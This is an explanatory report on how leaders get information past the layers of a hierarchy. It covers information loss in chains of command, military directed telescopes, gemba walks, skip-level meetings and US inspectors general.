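# Skip-level channels: how leaders get information past the layers of a hierarchy

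## What a skip-level channel is and what it is meant to correct

A skip-level channel is any route by which information reaches the leader of an organization without passing through the managers in between. Leaders open these channels because people at the bottom of an organization often know things that people at the top do not. A well-known example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post based partly on the sociologist Harold Wilensky's book *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), subordinate officers saw and understood the warning signs, but what they knew did not reach the chiefs of the Army and the Navy. The warnings probably look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, but it is common for several ranks to separate the person who knows something from the person with the power to act on it, and for the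 information not to get through.

Information ordinarily moves through the chain of command, in which orders and information pass only between adjacent levels of a hierarchy. A nurse tells the ward manager, who tells the head of nursing, and so on up. This report calls anyone between the leader and the people doing the work a middle manager, however senior. A skip-level channel carries information past at least one middle manager. A hospital director can create one by spending a morning on the ward, reading letters from nurses, or sending a trusted doctor to look around. Asking the head of nursing for longer reports does not create one, because the head of nursing still decides what goes into them.

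### Why layers lose information

Managers have to condense what they pass up to their bosses. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), a page of maxims about information and networks, borrows a rule from the economist Anthony Downs that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given period. A manager with ten subordinates who each write her two pages a week receives twenty pages. If she and nine other managers like her forwarded everything, their boss would get two hundred. So she writes two pages of her own and leaves out the rest. When one official after another does this, the information that reaches the top differs greatly in quality from the original.

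Some of the loss has nothing to do with length. An economist writing for Econlib, an economics website, calls the process "information leakage" and describes how it happens even when everyone is honest. Experts use jargon because it is precise, and a manager who translates it for a superior makes it easier to read but less exact. Figures of speech can also be misunderstood when they are passed on. The economist once told students in Louisiana that a blizzard with a well-defined eye and winds of 85 miles an hour was a "hurricane with snow". That gave them the right idea of how serious the storm was, but someone who hears the phrase at third hand may take it literally. A puzzled leader cannot easily ask what the expert meant, because the question and the answer have to pass through the same offices.

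Suppose, for illustration, that each handover keeps 80 percent of what matters in a message. Then 64 percent remains after two handovers, 51 percent after three, and 41 percent after four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). By then more than half of the content is lost, even though no single manager did especially badly. If each of n handovers keeps a share r, the share that arrives is rⁿ. The economist Gordon Tullock described this process as "whispering down the lane". Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes him as saying that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also with the complexity of the message.

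Some hierarchies have many more than four handovers. In *People on People on People*, a paper on the hierarchy of the US federal government, Light (2017) writes that in 2002 nurses in veterans' hospitals reported upward through nine formal layers and air traffic controllers through twelve. If 80 percent of the information survived each handover, 13 percent of what the nurses knew would arrive after nine handovers, and 7 percent of what the controllers knew after twelve. Both groups reported through nineteen layers when Light includes the informal layers of gatekeepers, such as chiefs of staff. Even if each manager passed on 95 percent, only 38 percent would arrive after nineteen handovers.

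The model is crude. It treats each loss as independent of the one before, but a manager who knows the work may notice a gap in a report and fill it. Much of what a good summary leaves out is also not worth the leader's time.

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) doubted that these errors usually correct themselves. He hypothesizes that officials inevitably distort what they relay, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate as the number of levels rises. He attributes this to self-interest, since officials depend on their superiors for promotion. Some officials, whom he calls climbers, want more power, income and prestige, while those he calls conservers want to keep what they have. Neither type seems to gain by reporting bad news to superiors. The leader of a tall hierarchy may therefore get a picture that is too optimistic and that reflects the leader's own preconceptions.

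Filtering out bad news is worse than losing news at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten pieces of good news and ten of bad start at the bottom, and that each of four managers passes on all the good news but only 80 percent of the bad. The leader hears ten good items and about four bad ones, so the share of bad news has fallen from half to less than a third. A leader who finds a report thin can ask for more, but can't tell from a biased report that anything is missing.

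Even without many layers, a good deal of information can be lost between leaders and their immediate subordinates. *Enemies of Intelligence* recalls that in 1950 nobody had the courage to tell President Truman and General MacArthur that they might be mistaken about China's strategy in Korea, though men of that rank have close advisers. Downs observed that top officials value personal loyalty in their immediate subordinates because they need people whose discretion they can rely on. A leader who chooses people for their discretion may not get candour from them.

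### What bypassing can correct

A direct channel has one handover, or none if the leader watches the work in person, so information is not lost repeatedly on the way up. But the leader can hear from only a small share of employees this way. Suppose one employee in a hundred knows about a serious fault and the leader talks with twenty employees picked at random. The chance that any of the twenty knows about it is about 18 percent. A hundred conversations would raise it to 63 percent, but few leaders have time for that many. The chain of command loses more information but can draw on everyone. The economist at Econlib describes the same trade-off in terms of an organization's size. As a bureaucracy of experts grows, it gathers more information in total but transmits it less reliably, so in theory there is a best size, though he does not say what it is.

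A small sample works much better as a check on something the leader has already heard. If the official report puts late repairs at 5 percent, and the leader looks up ten repairs at random and finds four of them late, the report is probably wrong, because a true rate of 5 percent would produce four or more late repairs only about once in a thousand tries. Downs had this use in mind. He wrote that redundant information channels and devices for bypassing intermediate levels both look inefficient, but that top officials need them to check how much distortion the official channels contain. In his theory, which he published in full as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), bypassing and redundant channels both help correct a chain of command that the leader keeps using.

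According to *Enemies of Intelligence*, Wilensky's chapter argues that hierarchy encourages people to conceal and misrepresent information, for example by hiding bad news. In his view, high-ranking people also undervalue what low-ranking people know, and an emphasis on loyalty and conformity stifles critical questions. He named three possible remedies: flatter hierarchies, task forces that work on a single issue, and alternative channels of communication.

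Flattening the hierarchy seems the most thorough of these, since it reduces the number of handovers for everybody, but it is hard to sustain. Across the US cabinet departments, Light counted 17 layers of leadership titles in 1960 and 71 in 2016, though no department had all 71 (Defense had the most, with 37). In his published counts, the total fell only once, from 64 in 2004 to 61 in 2010, and then rose again. A leader who wants to hear from the bottom this year may find it easier to go around the layers than to remove them.

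But Wilensky did not expect any one reform to cure the problem. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence 3* (2010), a later post on the same blog, quotes his conclusion that however far reorganization goes, "the basic sources of distortion remain in some degree". They remain because they come from things organizations need. Difficult tasks require specialists, staff must be motivated and controlled, coordination requires a centre, decisions seem to require direct answers, and outside competition requires secrecy. The blogger objects that Wilensky could not have foreseen the alternatives to hierarchy that have appeared since 1967. Those alternatives may weaken his argument for some firms. But Downs thought that every bureau must have a hierarchy of authority and that it was fruitless to look for a large organization without the tensions this causes.

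Wilensky also wrote that good intelligence is "enormously difficult to listen to". No channel solves that, because a leader can hear a fact from the person who knows it best and still not believe it.

### How the channels differ

The routes around middle managers differ so much that evidence about one may not apply to another. The most important differences are who starts the contact, who vets what the speaker says, who can punish the speaker, and whether the leader only listens or also gives orders.

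In some skip-level channels, the leader initiates contact. On a gemba walk, a manager visits the place where work is done to watch it and talk with the people doing it. In a skip-level meeting, a leader meets with employees two or more levels below, usually without their own manager. In both, the leader picks the time and most of the topics, and so may never ask about the thing that is going wrong. In other channels, the worker initiates contact by calling a reporting line or pulling an andon cord, a cord or button that signals a problem on a production line and stops the line if the problem is not solved in time. The worker knows where the problem is but must choose to report it. When no reports come in, a leader cannot easily tell whether the workplace is healthy or workers are afraid to speak up.

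Vetting a raw report means checking its source, whether it is independent of other reports, and whether it fits other evidence before anyone uses it. Middle managers do some of this when they condense reports, so a leader who bypasses them to hear what they leave out also loses their checks. An inspector general, who investigates an organization from inside it and reports outside its ordinary chain of command, can interview other witnesses and pull the records before the leader hears anything. In a skip-level meeting, the leader has to judge the story alone and on the spot, and may act on a report that is vivid but wrong.

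Employees who use a skip-level channel also risk retaliation. An employee who tells the director about a problem usually still works for the same middle manager afterward, and that manager may guess who talked. Reporting lines deal with this by making reports either anonymous, so that nobody learns who reported, or confidential, so that the recipient knows the name but keeps it secret. Confidential reporting allows follow-up questions but requires the employee to trust the recipient. If a failing project is the leader's own favourite, the leader also has a motive to punish the employee for reporting it, and a stronger one than anyone else's.

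A leader who has just seen a problem will be tempted to give orders on the spot, with good reason, because instructions degrade on the way down much as reports do on the way up. Downs held that officials interpret orders to benefit themselves or their section, and that in a hierarchy with many levels the work at the bottom may end up unrelated to what the top wanted. Light found that policy guidance for nurses in veterans' hospitals came down through forty-three sign-offs and their budgets through sixty-three. A direct order bypasses these layers, but it also gives the worker two bosses and leaves the middle manager answerable for a decision somebody else made.

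There are four main views on how a leader should learn what is happening lower in the hierarchy. One is that leaders should look for themselves, either in person or through what the military historian Martin van Creveld called directed telescopes, trusted observers whom a commander sends to look at chosen points and report directly to him. Another is that an independent office should investigate, since it has the time and skill that a leader lacks, although Downs argues that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another. A third is that workers should raise the alarm, because they are usually the first to see that something is wrong. The fourth is that information should keep to the chain of command, because bypassing middle managers gives them less reason to gather it and pass it on. Migrow's *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information* gives this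 view some formal support. In its model, under simple conditions, the best network for drawing out what employees know has a single intermediary who communicates directly with the manager.

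## The view that leaders should look for themselves

### The directed telescope

Armies probably have the longest record of leaders going around their subordinates for information. Griffin's *The Directed Telescope* (1985), a historical study for the US Army, traces the practice to Alexander the Great, whose young staff officers served as couriers and observers when his columns marched far apart. Van Creveld thought command in war has always been, above all, a search for certainty. Commanders usually chose young, fairly junior officers as their "directed telescopes" in this search.

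Commanders wanted such people because ordinary reports can lose information on their way up. *The Role of Battle Captains in Brigade and Battalion Tactical Operations Centers* (Engel, 1999), a US Army thesis, quotes van Creveld, who attributes this to standardized forms as well as the number of stages a report passes through. A form may record how many men are fit for duty but not whether they trust their colonel. Griffin writes that Napoleon found his units' reports short on detail and weakest on leadership and morale, which they often left out or described with bias. A commander who reports on these subjects is in effect reporting on himself.

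Napoleon and the commanders who copied him still relied heavily on routine reports. In van Creveld's scheme, the commander should use regular reports to decide which questions to ask and the telescope to answer them. In Engel's example, a board at battalion headquarters lists half of one company's tanks as fully fit for action, compared with 85 percent in the other companies. The board doesn't show the reason, so the commander sends someone to that company to find out.

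The observers' authority varied widely. Some only carried messages, and Griffin thinks they were least useful in that role. Others collected facts, or judged what they saw and recommended changes. Officers of the Prussian general staff had the most authority and could direct changes on the spot. Ulysses S. Grant gave his aides nearly as much before the fighting at Petersburg in the American Civil War, which meant they carried orders down as well as information up. He told them to discuss his orders with him until they knew what he would want in any contingency. If there was no time to consult headquarters, they were to explain his views to the commanders at the front and urge them to act.

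### Napoleon's aides and Montgomery's majors

Napoleon used two groups of observers. According to Engel, one consisted of eight to twelve experienced senior officers, whom Napoleon sent on long missions with little guidance, and the other of about a dozen young officers with narrower errands. Griffin reproduces some of their instructions. General Bertrand was to leave at dawn for Worms and make sure the Guard's preparations for crossing the river were under way, then check the defences and provisions at Kassel, then visit the fortress of Hanau and judge whether a surprise attack could take it. An aide named Lebrun had a broader task. He was to visit one corps and describe its commander, the state of its infantry, artillery, supply trains, magazines and hospitals, and the rumours going around the camp, which no standard return would have included.

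The best-documented modern case is the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery. As a young staff officer in the First World War, he heard a chief of staff ask, after the fighting at Passchendaele, why nobody had told him what conditions the soldiers faced. Montgomery vowed never to be so ignorant himself. When he commanded the 21st Army Group in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, he kept six to eight liaison officers, most of them majors, at his command post. He chose them personally, and all were combat veterans, many of whom had been wounded.

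After a morning briefing, Montgomery's officers travelled to different parts of the front, and later they reported back to him in person. Dick Malone, a Canadian major, had orders to bring "no highlights, exact details": where the forward patrols and company command posts really were, how much ammunition the front line had, how many casualties and prisoners there were, what the local commander had done that day and what he planned for the next. Malone also had to see that commander in person. Winston Churchill once watched the officers report for nearly two hours while Montgomery questioned each of them closely. Churchill called their reports "an invaluable cross-check" on the written accounts from the various headquarters and commanders.

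Griffin finds it surprising that most of these officers did not want a career in the army. That may be partly why the system worked. A major who plans to leave when the war ends has less to gain by pleasing his superiors than the career officials Downs described.

Montgomery also drew on a separate regiment known as Phantom, which the British had created in 1939. Phantom placed patrols with radios at division headquarters or with forward units. A patrol enciphered its news and sent it straight to a Phantom squadron beside army headquarters. The squadron deciphered and verified the news, then gave it to the operations staff. Phantom detachments at the corps and at neighbouring divisions listened to the same transmission, so several levels of command got the news at the same time. It usually arrived within half an hour of the event. When Allied forces closed the Falaise pocket in Normandy in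 1944, two corps commanders knew about it before the commanders of the leading divisions did.

Phantom and Montgomery's majors corrected different faults. Phantom officers could transmit only facts, not their own conclusions, and each message had to name its source, usually a staff officer or the commander of the unit they were with. Phantom removed most of the handovers between the division and the army. But if a division was wrong about where its own troops were, Phantom could pass the mistake to the army in half an hour. Montgomery's majors had a better chance of catching such a mistake because they went forward to look.

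### Resentment and misuse

Many commanders disliked having these visitors. An American commander in Normandy greeted his Phantom officer with words like "What the hell are you doing here?", and others regarded Phantom's men as spies from higher headquarters. General George Patton converted a cavalry group into a similar service for his Third Army, and some of the officers it visited compared its patrols to the Gestapo. Army headquarters also consistently knew more than the corps headquarters between it and the fighting, which added to the resentment.

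Patton's service dealt with the suspicion by forbidding its officers to send a message until the division's operations staff had checked and approved it. Griffin reports that this usually calmed people, and some divisions later asked for patrols to go with them on deep attacks. But the rule seems to have a considerable drawback, because a division that approves messages about itself regains some of the control over content that a skip-level channel is supposed to take away. This probably did little harm to reports of where the front line was, since the division also wanted the army to have that right, but it would work much worse for a report that the division commander had lost his nerve.

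In the French army of the First World War, the observers had too much power. Joseph Joffre, the army's commander, sent captains and majors to inspect units and report directly to him, and many commanders lost their posts because of adverse reports. Griffin thinks the system still helped people up and down the chain understand their orders. But an officer who knows that a visiting captain can end his career has a strong reason to show him only what looks good. Eisenhower praised the American information services after the Second World War, but warned that careless handling could make them "a most objectionable thing" that damaged relations between commanders at different levels.

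Griffin also records commanders who accepted their observers' accounts without question and made decisions that led to failure in battle. Montgomery's habit of challenging his officers, which one of them found gruelling, was a partial safeguard against this.

Engel, following van Creveld, describes a different kind of misuse in Vietnam. Formal reports had filled up with statistics such as body counts, so commanders went to look from helicopters. Often only one company was fighting at a time. The battalion commander circled above it, with the brigade commander above him, then the division commander, and sometimes the commander of the whole field force, all watching the company's captain. Van Creveld judged that they frequently almost paralysed the action they were supposed to monitor.

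Griffin concludes that the value of the directed telescope far outweighed its problems, and that abuses were the exception. His evidence cannot settle this, because he had limited time, chose cases according to the sources his college held, and wrote mostly about famous commanders. His main contrast is the Battle of the Somme in 1916, where the British commander Douglas Haig had no effective observers. Haig's army suffered almost 60,000 casualties in a single day, and headquarters took days to learn the scale of the defeat. Better observers would surely have shortened that delay, but it is less clear that they would have prevented the losses. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of good observers from the effect of good generals. Griffin credits Robert E. Lee with using his aides efficiently, but Lee still lost the American Civil War.

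### The gemba walk

In the industrial version of this view, the leader usually goes in person. Gemba is Japanese for "actual place", and Toyota's managers use the word for the place where people make the product or deliver the service. Taiichi Ohno, a Toyota executive, led development of the gemba walk. Fujio Cho, a later chairman of the company, summed up the method as "Go see, ask why, show respect."

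John Shook, who worked for Toyota for eleven years, describes such a walk in his foreword to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Gemba Walks* (2013). In 1993 he took James Womack, an academic known for his research on car manufacturing, to a factory that supplied parts to Toyota. Within two minutes Womack asked why the workers were packing identical parts in small returnable containers for Ontario and in a large cardboard box for California. Toyota's own plants had asked for different things, so the supplier had to make the parts in uneven quantities and keep several kinds of packaging in stock. A report from the supplier might well have listed late or uneven production as the supplier's problem, when Toyota's requests were the cause.

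The story is a little less impressive as evidence of discovery, because people at the supplier had recently identified the packaging problem that Womack noticed so quickly. Noticing a known problem can still be useful, since a supplier may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to change what its customer orders. A visitor from the customer's side can take the problem back to someone who can change the order.

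Shook (2023), in *How to Go to the Gemba*, says the leader should begin the walk by choosing a process and asking the people who run it what they are trying to achieve, in general and that day. Shook suggests starting as close as possible to the customer and working backwards. If patients at a hospital wait for hours for their medicines on the day they go home, for example, the director might trace one prescription back from the patient's bed to the ward desk and then to the pharmacy, and think about what the work would look like if it flowed without stopping.

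The director watches before she asks for explanations, following Shook's order of questions: "what", "why", "what if" and "why not". At the pharmacy, she first sees that forty prescriptions arrive together at noon. She then asks why, and the pharmacist says that the doctors write them all after their morning rounds. Next she asks what would happen if the doctors wrote some the evening before. If nobody can think of a reason why not, the pharmacist and the ward staff can try it the next day. If she had begun with "Why are you so slow?", the pharmacist would have defended the pharmacy and might never have mentioned the rounds.

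The director should leave the correction to the people who do the work, or at least make it with them. Shook warns that chief executives who try to remove waste themselves often create more than they prevent, and his first rule is to do no harm. A hospital laboratory newsletter from Henry Ford Health (2012) describes the walk as a way of teaching staff to see problems and help solve them. The director might order the doctors to write prescriptions in the evening without knowing that test results come back at nine in the morning and change half of them.

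Respect, the last part of Cho's phrase, includes looking for signs that the work overburdens people. One reader commented under Shook's article that observing workers feels like going to the zoo, and a leader who watches silently with a clipboard may well give that impression. Shook says he based his guidelines on his experience as an invited outside adviser. An adviser who asks "Why do you do it that way?" sounds curious, but the same question from the chief executive can sound like a reprimand.

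### Management by walking around

Management by walking around, a habit for which the American electronics company Hewlett-Packard became known, differs from the gemba walk. Managers drop in on workshops and offices without a fixed route and talk with whoever is there. Advocates hope that people who see the boss often will mention things they would never put in a memo.

A gemba walk has a chosen process and a purpose, and often a regular schedule. The leader should come away able to explain why that process behaves as it does. A manager who has walked around without such a plan should know the people better and have some sense of their mood. This looser practice can turn up a problem that nobody thought to put on a schedule, but it favours whoever is near the door and likes to talk. A gemba walk can reach quieter people further away, provided they work on the process the leader picked.

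### The skip-level meeting

Some things are hard to see on a walk, such as a manager humiliating people behind a closed door. In a skip-level meeting, the leader can ask about them. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, published a guide to these meetings by Paul Falcone in 2018. In his example, a vice president meets the team of a director who reports to her, seeing managers and supervisors one at a time and the remaining staff in small groups. She asks about the team's culture and how satisfied and engaged people are.

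Falcone recommends being fully open about the meetings and telling the director about them beforehand. In his example, the vice president also meets the teams of all her other direct reports, which makes the meetings look less like an investigation of one person. Afterwards she tells the director what the staff said and asks for his view.

In Falcone's example, the vice president then disciplines the director. She writes to him that six of the eight people she interviewed described his leadership as lacking, apathetic or caustic, and cites his employee survey scores, which are between 2 and 4 on a nine-point scale. She gives him a written warning and announces another round of meetings for the next quarter. Falcone also advises using figures such as staff turnover and production, which are harder to dispute.

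This relies fairly heavily on a weak method. In the guide, the leader begins with a suspicion about the director, and someone who expects complaints will tend to hear them as confirmation. The survey scores may not be independent evidence, because the same eight people may have supplied them. In the example, the director replies that his staff are burned out by small pay rises, rising health care costs and constant change. The vice president treats this as a refusal to take responsibility. She may be right, but pay and constant change often result from decisions made above the director, possibly by her.

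The example also suggests that a leader should not promise to keep everything said at such a meeting confidential. Once she tells the director that six of eight people criticized him, he can make a good guess at who they were. She can promise to leave out names, and warn people that details may give them away. She also should not promise to overrule or remove the director, because she has not yet heard his side and the promise would make hearing it a formality. It seems safer to promise a date by which the staff will learn what she has decided.

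### Whether seeing beats reading

All of these methods rest on the idea that a leader learns more by seeing a place or talking to its people than by reading about it. This is clearly right for some kinds of information. A visitor can ask a second question when the first answer is vague, and can notice things that nobody thought worth reporting, like the two kinds of packaging. But a visitor can't tell that a machine has a 5 percent error rate by standing next to it, and slow changes over several years are much easier to see in a table. A leader may also give one memorable scene more weight than many ordinary cases she did not see.

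The more serious objection is that leaders often do not see the place in its normal state. Hosts who know about a visit clean up, put their best people on the shift and rehearse their answers. Employees may be too afraid to say much of substance to someone so senior, and middle managers may coach them beforehand. Leaders also have time for only a few visits.

Choosing sites at random partly solves this problem. Suppose that a company has forty sites, four of which have a serious fault, and that its chief executive visits twelve different sites a year. If her managers choose the sites and know where the faults are, they can keep her away from all four. If she chooses at random, she has a 78 percent chance of visiting at least one of the four during the year. But if each faulty site hides its fault half the time, her chance of finding any falls to 48 percent. Random choice therefore makes it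 harder for managers to steer her away from faults, but does much less to stop sites from hiding them. To prevent that, she would also need to arrive unannounced, which conflicts with Falcone's advice to be open about the meetings and can make a visit feel like a raid.

Repeat visits also make staging harder, because keeping up a performance is tiring. The talk reproduced in Industrial Guide's *“Gemba” (Japanese term) means “The real place”* (2025) recommends making someone responsible for repeating the walks along every process "forever". The German army's practice in the First World War is a better argument for repeat visits. Every week, each staff officer visited his own section of the front line with a questionnaire on morale, supply and fortifications. Griffin writes that unit commanders gradually stopped treating these officers as outsiders, told them more and spoke more candidly. However,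 an officer who has spent months with a unit may start to make excuses for it.

Choosing sites at random also makes it harder to get to know any of them through repeated visits. A chief executive who draws twelve of forty sites each year will see any given site about once every three years, and will be a stranger each time. If she instead visits the same three sites every quarter, she will know them well but learn nothing about the other thirty-seven. Montgomery avoided this choice by using several observers, who could each get to know part of the front while he heard about all of it every evening. But a leader who relies on observers no longer sees for herself, and what she learns depends on how well she picks them and how hard she questions them.

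The advocates' best reply is probably that leaders can use visits mainly to check the official reports, as Downs wanted. The German questionnaire was useful for this because an officer who fills in the same items each week can compare his answers with what the unit sent through normal channels. The possibility of a check may also improve reports from places that nobody visits. Van Creveld thought that the telescope should keep subordinates alert, and Griffin cites three retired generals who argued in a 1970 book that observers from higher headquarters quietly encourage factual reporting. In the company with forty sites, each site manager faces a 30 percent chance of a visit in any year. That may be enough to discourage a false figure that any visitor could disprove on arrival, but hardly one that takes a week with the records to disprove.

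When what a leader sees on a visit contradicts a report, the report may be false, or she may have come on an unusual day. To find out which, she has to go through records and talk to several people separately, and few leaders have time to do that more than occasionally. Even when she finds out what is wrong, the problem may persist. A trial of leaders' visits in hospitals gives some reason to doubt that seeing a problem leads to fixing it.

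## The view that an independent office should look: inspectors general

An inspector general can do the checking that few leaders have time for. The office has full-time staff, a legal right to the records, and no part in the work it inspects. In the US federal government, about 13,800 people worked in more than 70 such offices in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), to which the offices belong.

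Some of the cases in CIGIE's report would have been very hard for a leader to find by walking around. The inspector general of Amtrak, the passenger railway, identified 61 employees who had taken cash to let medical providers bill their health insurance for false claims. Another 58 had already left the company or faced criminal charges, and the scheme cost Amtrak over $12 million. A visitor would have seen only people doing their ordinary jobs. At the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that looks after the Capitol buildings, a supervisor was stealing copper and selling it. A leader who relied on the chain of command might have depended on that supervisor to report the theft.

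But such an office has its own hierarchy, as Downs warned. A complaint may pass through an intake clerk, an investigator and several supervisors before the inspector general signs anything, which restores some of the handovers that a skip-level channel should remove.

### To whom the inspector reports

The American army ran into the main difficulty in designing such an office almost as soon as it had one. In October 1777, during the War of Independence, a council of George Washington's generals agreed that the army needed an inspector general, mainly to teach every regiment the same drill. Congress created the post that December but gave it wider duties. Sanger writes in *The Inspector General's Department* that the inspector was to examine the army's discipline, strength, accounts, rations and arms, and the ability of all its officers. He would send his reports to the Board of War, through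 which Congress dealt with the army, and pass complaints to Congress. Congress chose Thomas Conway, an Irish-born veteran of the French army who had proposed a plan for the office in his letters.

This arrangement put Washington in the position of a middle manager, because Congress would hear about his army from someone who did not answer to him. According to an official U.S. Army history, Conway was a known critic of Washington and planned to make his office the field agency of the Board's president, Horatio Gates. Gates, who had just won a major victory at Saratoga while Washington had lost Philadelphia, was trying to give the Board control of military operations. Washington wrote to Congress against the appointment and kept Conway out of any role in the main army. Conway then offered to resign, apparently to strengthen his position, and Congress quickly accepted.

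Conway therefore seems to have inspected very little. He was formally independent of Washington, but he needed the army's cooperation to inspect it, and Washington could withhold that cooperation. He was also not neutral, because his independence from Washington made him depend on Washington's rivals.

Washington gave the work instead to Friedrich Wilhelm von Steuben, a Prussian veteran who reached the camp at Valley Forge in February 1778. Nobody could then get a correct count of the troops or their weapons, and soldiers took usable equipment home when their short enlistments ended. Steuben became temporary inspector general in March, under Washington's direction, and Congress confirmed him in May.

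Steuben soon asked for more independence, pointing out that the inspectors general of France and Prussia answered only to the king. He proposed answering to the Board of War while also reporting to Washington, with Congress settling any disagreement between the two men. Washington objected to the direct link with the Board. Many officers already resented the office, and Alexander Hamilton, then one of Washington's aides, had written that its reach "alarmed the officers of every rank for their rights".

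In February 1779 Congress settled on a compromise in which the inspector general answered to both Congress and the commander-in-chief. The two histories differ slightly on how reports reached the Board of War. Sanger writes that inspectors reported defects both to the officer who had ordered the inspection and to the Board. In the official history, they reported to the Board through that commander. The difference matters because a commander can delay or soften a report he forwards, but not one he only receives a copy of.

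From July 1779 the whole army had an inspection every month, and the inspections became very thorough. William North, who watched them, recalled Steuben and his assistants spending seven hours on a brigade of three small regiments, accounting for every absent man, handling every musket and counting the cartridges. Sanger, an army inspector general himself, credits Washington with saving the office by limiting its powers. He may be right, since officers who feared for their authority might have treated Steuben as Washington had treated Conway. But the outcome also suited Washington, and according to a U.S. Army page on the history of its inspectors, the tension created by this "dual requirement for information" continues today.

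### The Inspector General Act of 1978

The modern federal offices operate under the Inspector General Act of 1978, which also has inspectors report to two parties, the agency head and Congress. For the large departments, the President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The President must choose without regard to political affiliation, based on integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigation.

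Inside the agency, the inspector general works under the general supervision of only the agency head or the official next in rank. Under the text in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 4*, neither official may stop the inspector from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. The Act also gives inspectors access to all the agency's records that relate to its programmes, so an agency head who dislikes an inspector cannot lawfully withhold them. Conway had no such protections from Washington, who disliked him.

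The inspector general reports to the agency head twice a year, and the head must send the report to Congress within thirty days, with any comments. If a problem is "particularly serious or flagrant", the inspector general writes to the agency head at once, and the head has seven days to send the letter to the relevant committees of Congress. Officials call this the seven-day letter. It goes through the person it may embarrass, just as the messages of Patton's information service went through the divisions they described. Those divisions could refuse to approve a message, but an agency head can only add a reply.

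The defense secretary has more power over the department's inspector general than most agency heads have over theirs. He may stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence if he thinks national security requires it, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. The office has still examined some such subjects, and in 2007 it reported on how Pentagon officials had handled intelligence before the Iraq war.

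The Act offers much less protection against the President, who may remove an inspector general for any reason but must give both houses of Congress that reason at least thirty days beforehand. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 sitting inspectors general on the day he took office in 1981. Both parties seem to have been concerned, and later presidents generally avoided removals during a change of administration (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In 2020 Donald Trump gave the required notice when he removed two permanent inspectors general, but each time he explained only that he no longer had confidence in the official.

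Congress responded in 2022 by requiring more detail. The President must still give notice thirty days before removing an inspector general, but the notice must now include a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The amendment sets no standard for which reasons are good enough, so it is left to Congress to object during the thirty days if they look like a pretext.

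An agency can also influence its inspector general less openly, through funding. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) counts 22 offices that have no appropriation of their own and treats this as a threat to their independence. An inspector whose funding depends on the agency may hesitate to pursue a long and unwelcome inquiry, even if nobody tries to stop it.

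### From a complaint to a published report

Most complaints go no further than intake. In fiscal year 2025 the offices processed 825,027 hotline complaints and closed 15,916 investigations, about one for every 52 complaints. The comparison is rough because some investigations begin without a complaint, several complaints may concern the same matter, and an investigation may take years. CIGIE reports the sorting more clearly for its Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against inspectors general themselves. The committee received 4,178 communications that year. Its staff removed duplicates, unreliable information and matters outside its authority, which left 119 cases. The committee closed 69, referred 38 to other agencies, and still had 12 open. It completed four investigations.

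CIGIE also describes an inquiry that led to a published report, at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. In the autumn of 2023, news articles described a toxic and sexualized workplace there. The FDIC's inspector general examined the allegations with a team of auditors, investigators and lawyers. The first part of the team's report made six recommendations, including that executives model the agency's values and that the agency support employees who feared or suffered retaliation. The second part concerned five senior officials. The team found that certain senior officials had behaved inappropriately to some degree, and that some of their actions had failed to protect victims of harassment. None of the five still works at the FDIC, though CIGIE does not explain their departures.

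The inspectors added to the newspaper stories because they could demand records, interview staff and judge individual officials on the evidence. But the FDIC already had an inspector general during the harassment, and by CIGIE's own account the articles prompted the inquiry. Employees who feared retaliation may not have trusted any office inside the agency. The process was also slow, and the findings came out a year or more after the articles.

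### What the offices achieve

In its annual figures, released in February, CIGIE (2026) put the offices' "potential savings" for fiscal year 2025 at $65.6 billion. Their budgets came to about $3.9 billion, excluding the intelligence agencies' inspectors, whose budgets are classified. CIGIE presents this as a return of roughly $17 for every dollar, but the $65.6 billion is not money that the government has saved.

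About $45 billion of it comes from audit recommendations. Half of this is "funds to be put to better use", money that auditors think an agency could avoid spending or spend more effectively. The other half is "questioned costs", payments the auditors challenge, for instance for lack of proper evidence. Both kinds count even if the agency disagrees with the recommendation. The remaining $20.6 billion comes from investigations and consists of fines, restitution, settlements and forfeitures that courts ordered or parties agreed to, along with voluntary repayments. The government may not collect all of this money. For example, if a court orders a bankrupt fraudster to repay $11 million, the government may never receive most of it.

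As a hypothetical example, if agencies acted on half of the audit recommendations by value and the government collected half of the investigative total, the return would fall from $17 to a little over $8 per dollar. The actual return depends heavily on what happens after publication. The total also includes some results from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which CIGIE warns more than one office may report. It varies widely from year to year, too. Auditors recommended putting $14.6 billion to better use in 2019 and $74.6 billion in 2023, an increase that probably came more from a few very large recommendations than from better auditing.

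On the other hand, the figures leave out fraud that people never attempt because they fear an audit, and nobody knows how much of it there is. Even at a fraction of the advertised return, the offices could easily save more than they cost, but CIGIE's total cannot show how much more.

Paul Light made a more basic criticism in *Monitoring Government* (1993). He argued that inspectors general concentrate on compliance, which means finding breaches of rules after the fact and recommending penalties or tighter rules. They pay less attention to capacity, such as whether an agency has enough trained staff, working computers and a sensible programme to run. Breaches are easier to prove and count, and finding them earns credit with Congress sooner. But an agency that follows every rule can still fail because it has too few people to do the work.

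The 2025 report partly supports this criticism. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found $548 million in unsupported costs in a relief programme for farm and food workers, because the agency in charge could not show how it had ensured that 15 grant recipients used the money properly. That is a serious gap, but a leader could not learn from this finding whether the workers got the help they needed.

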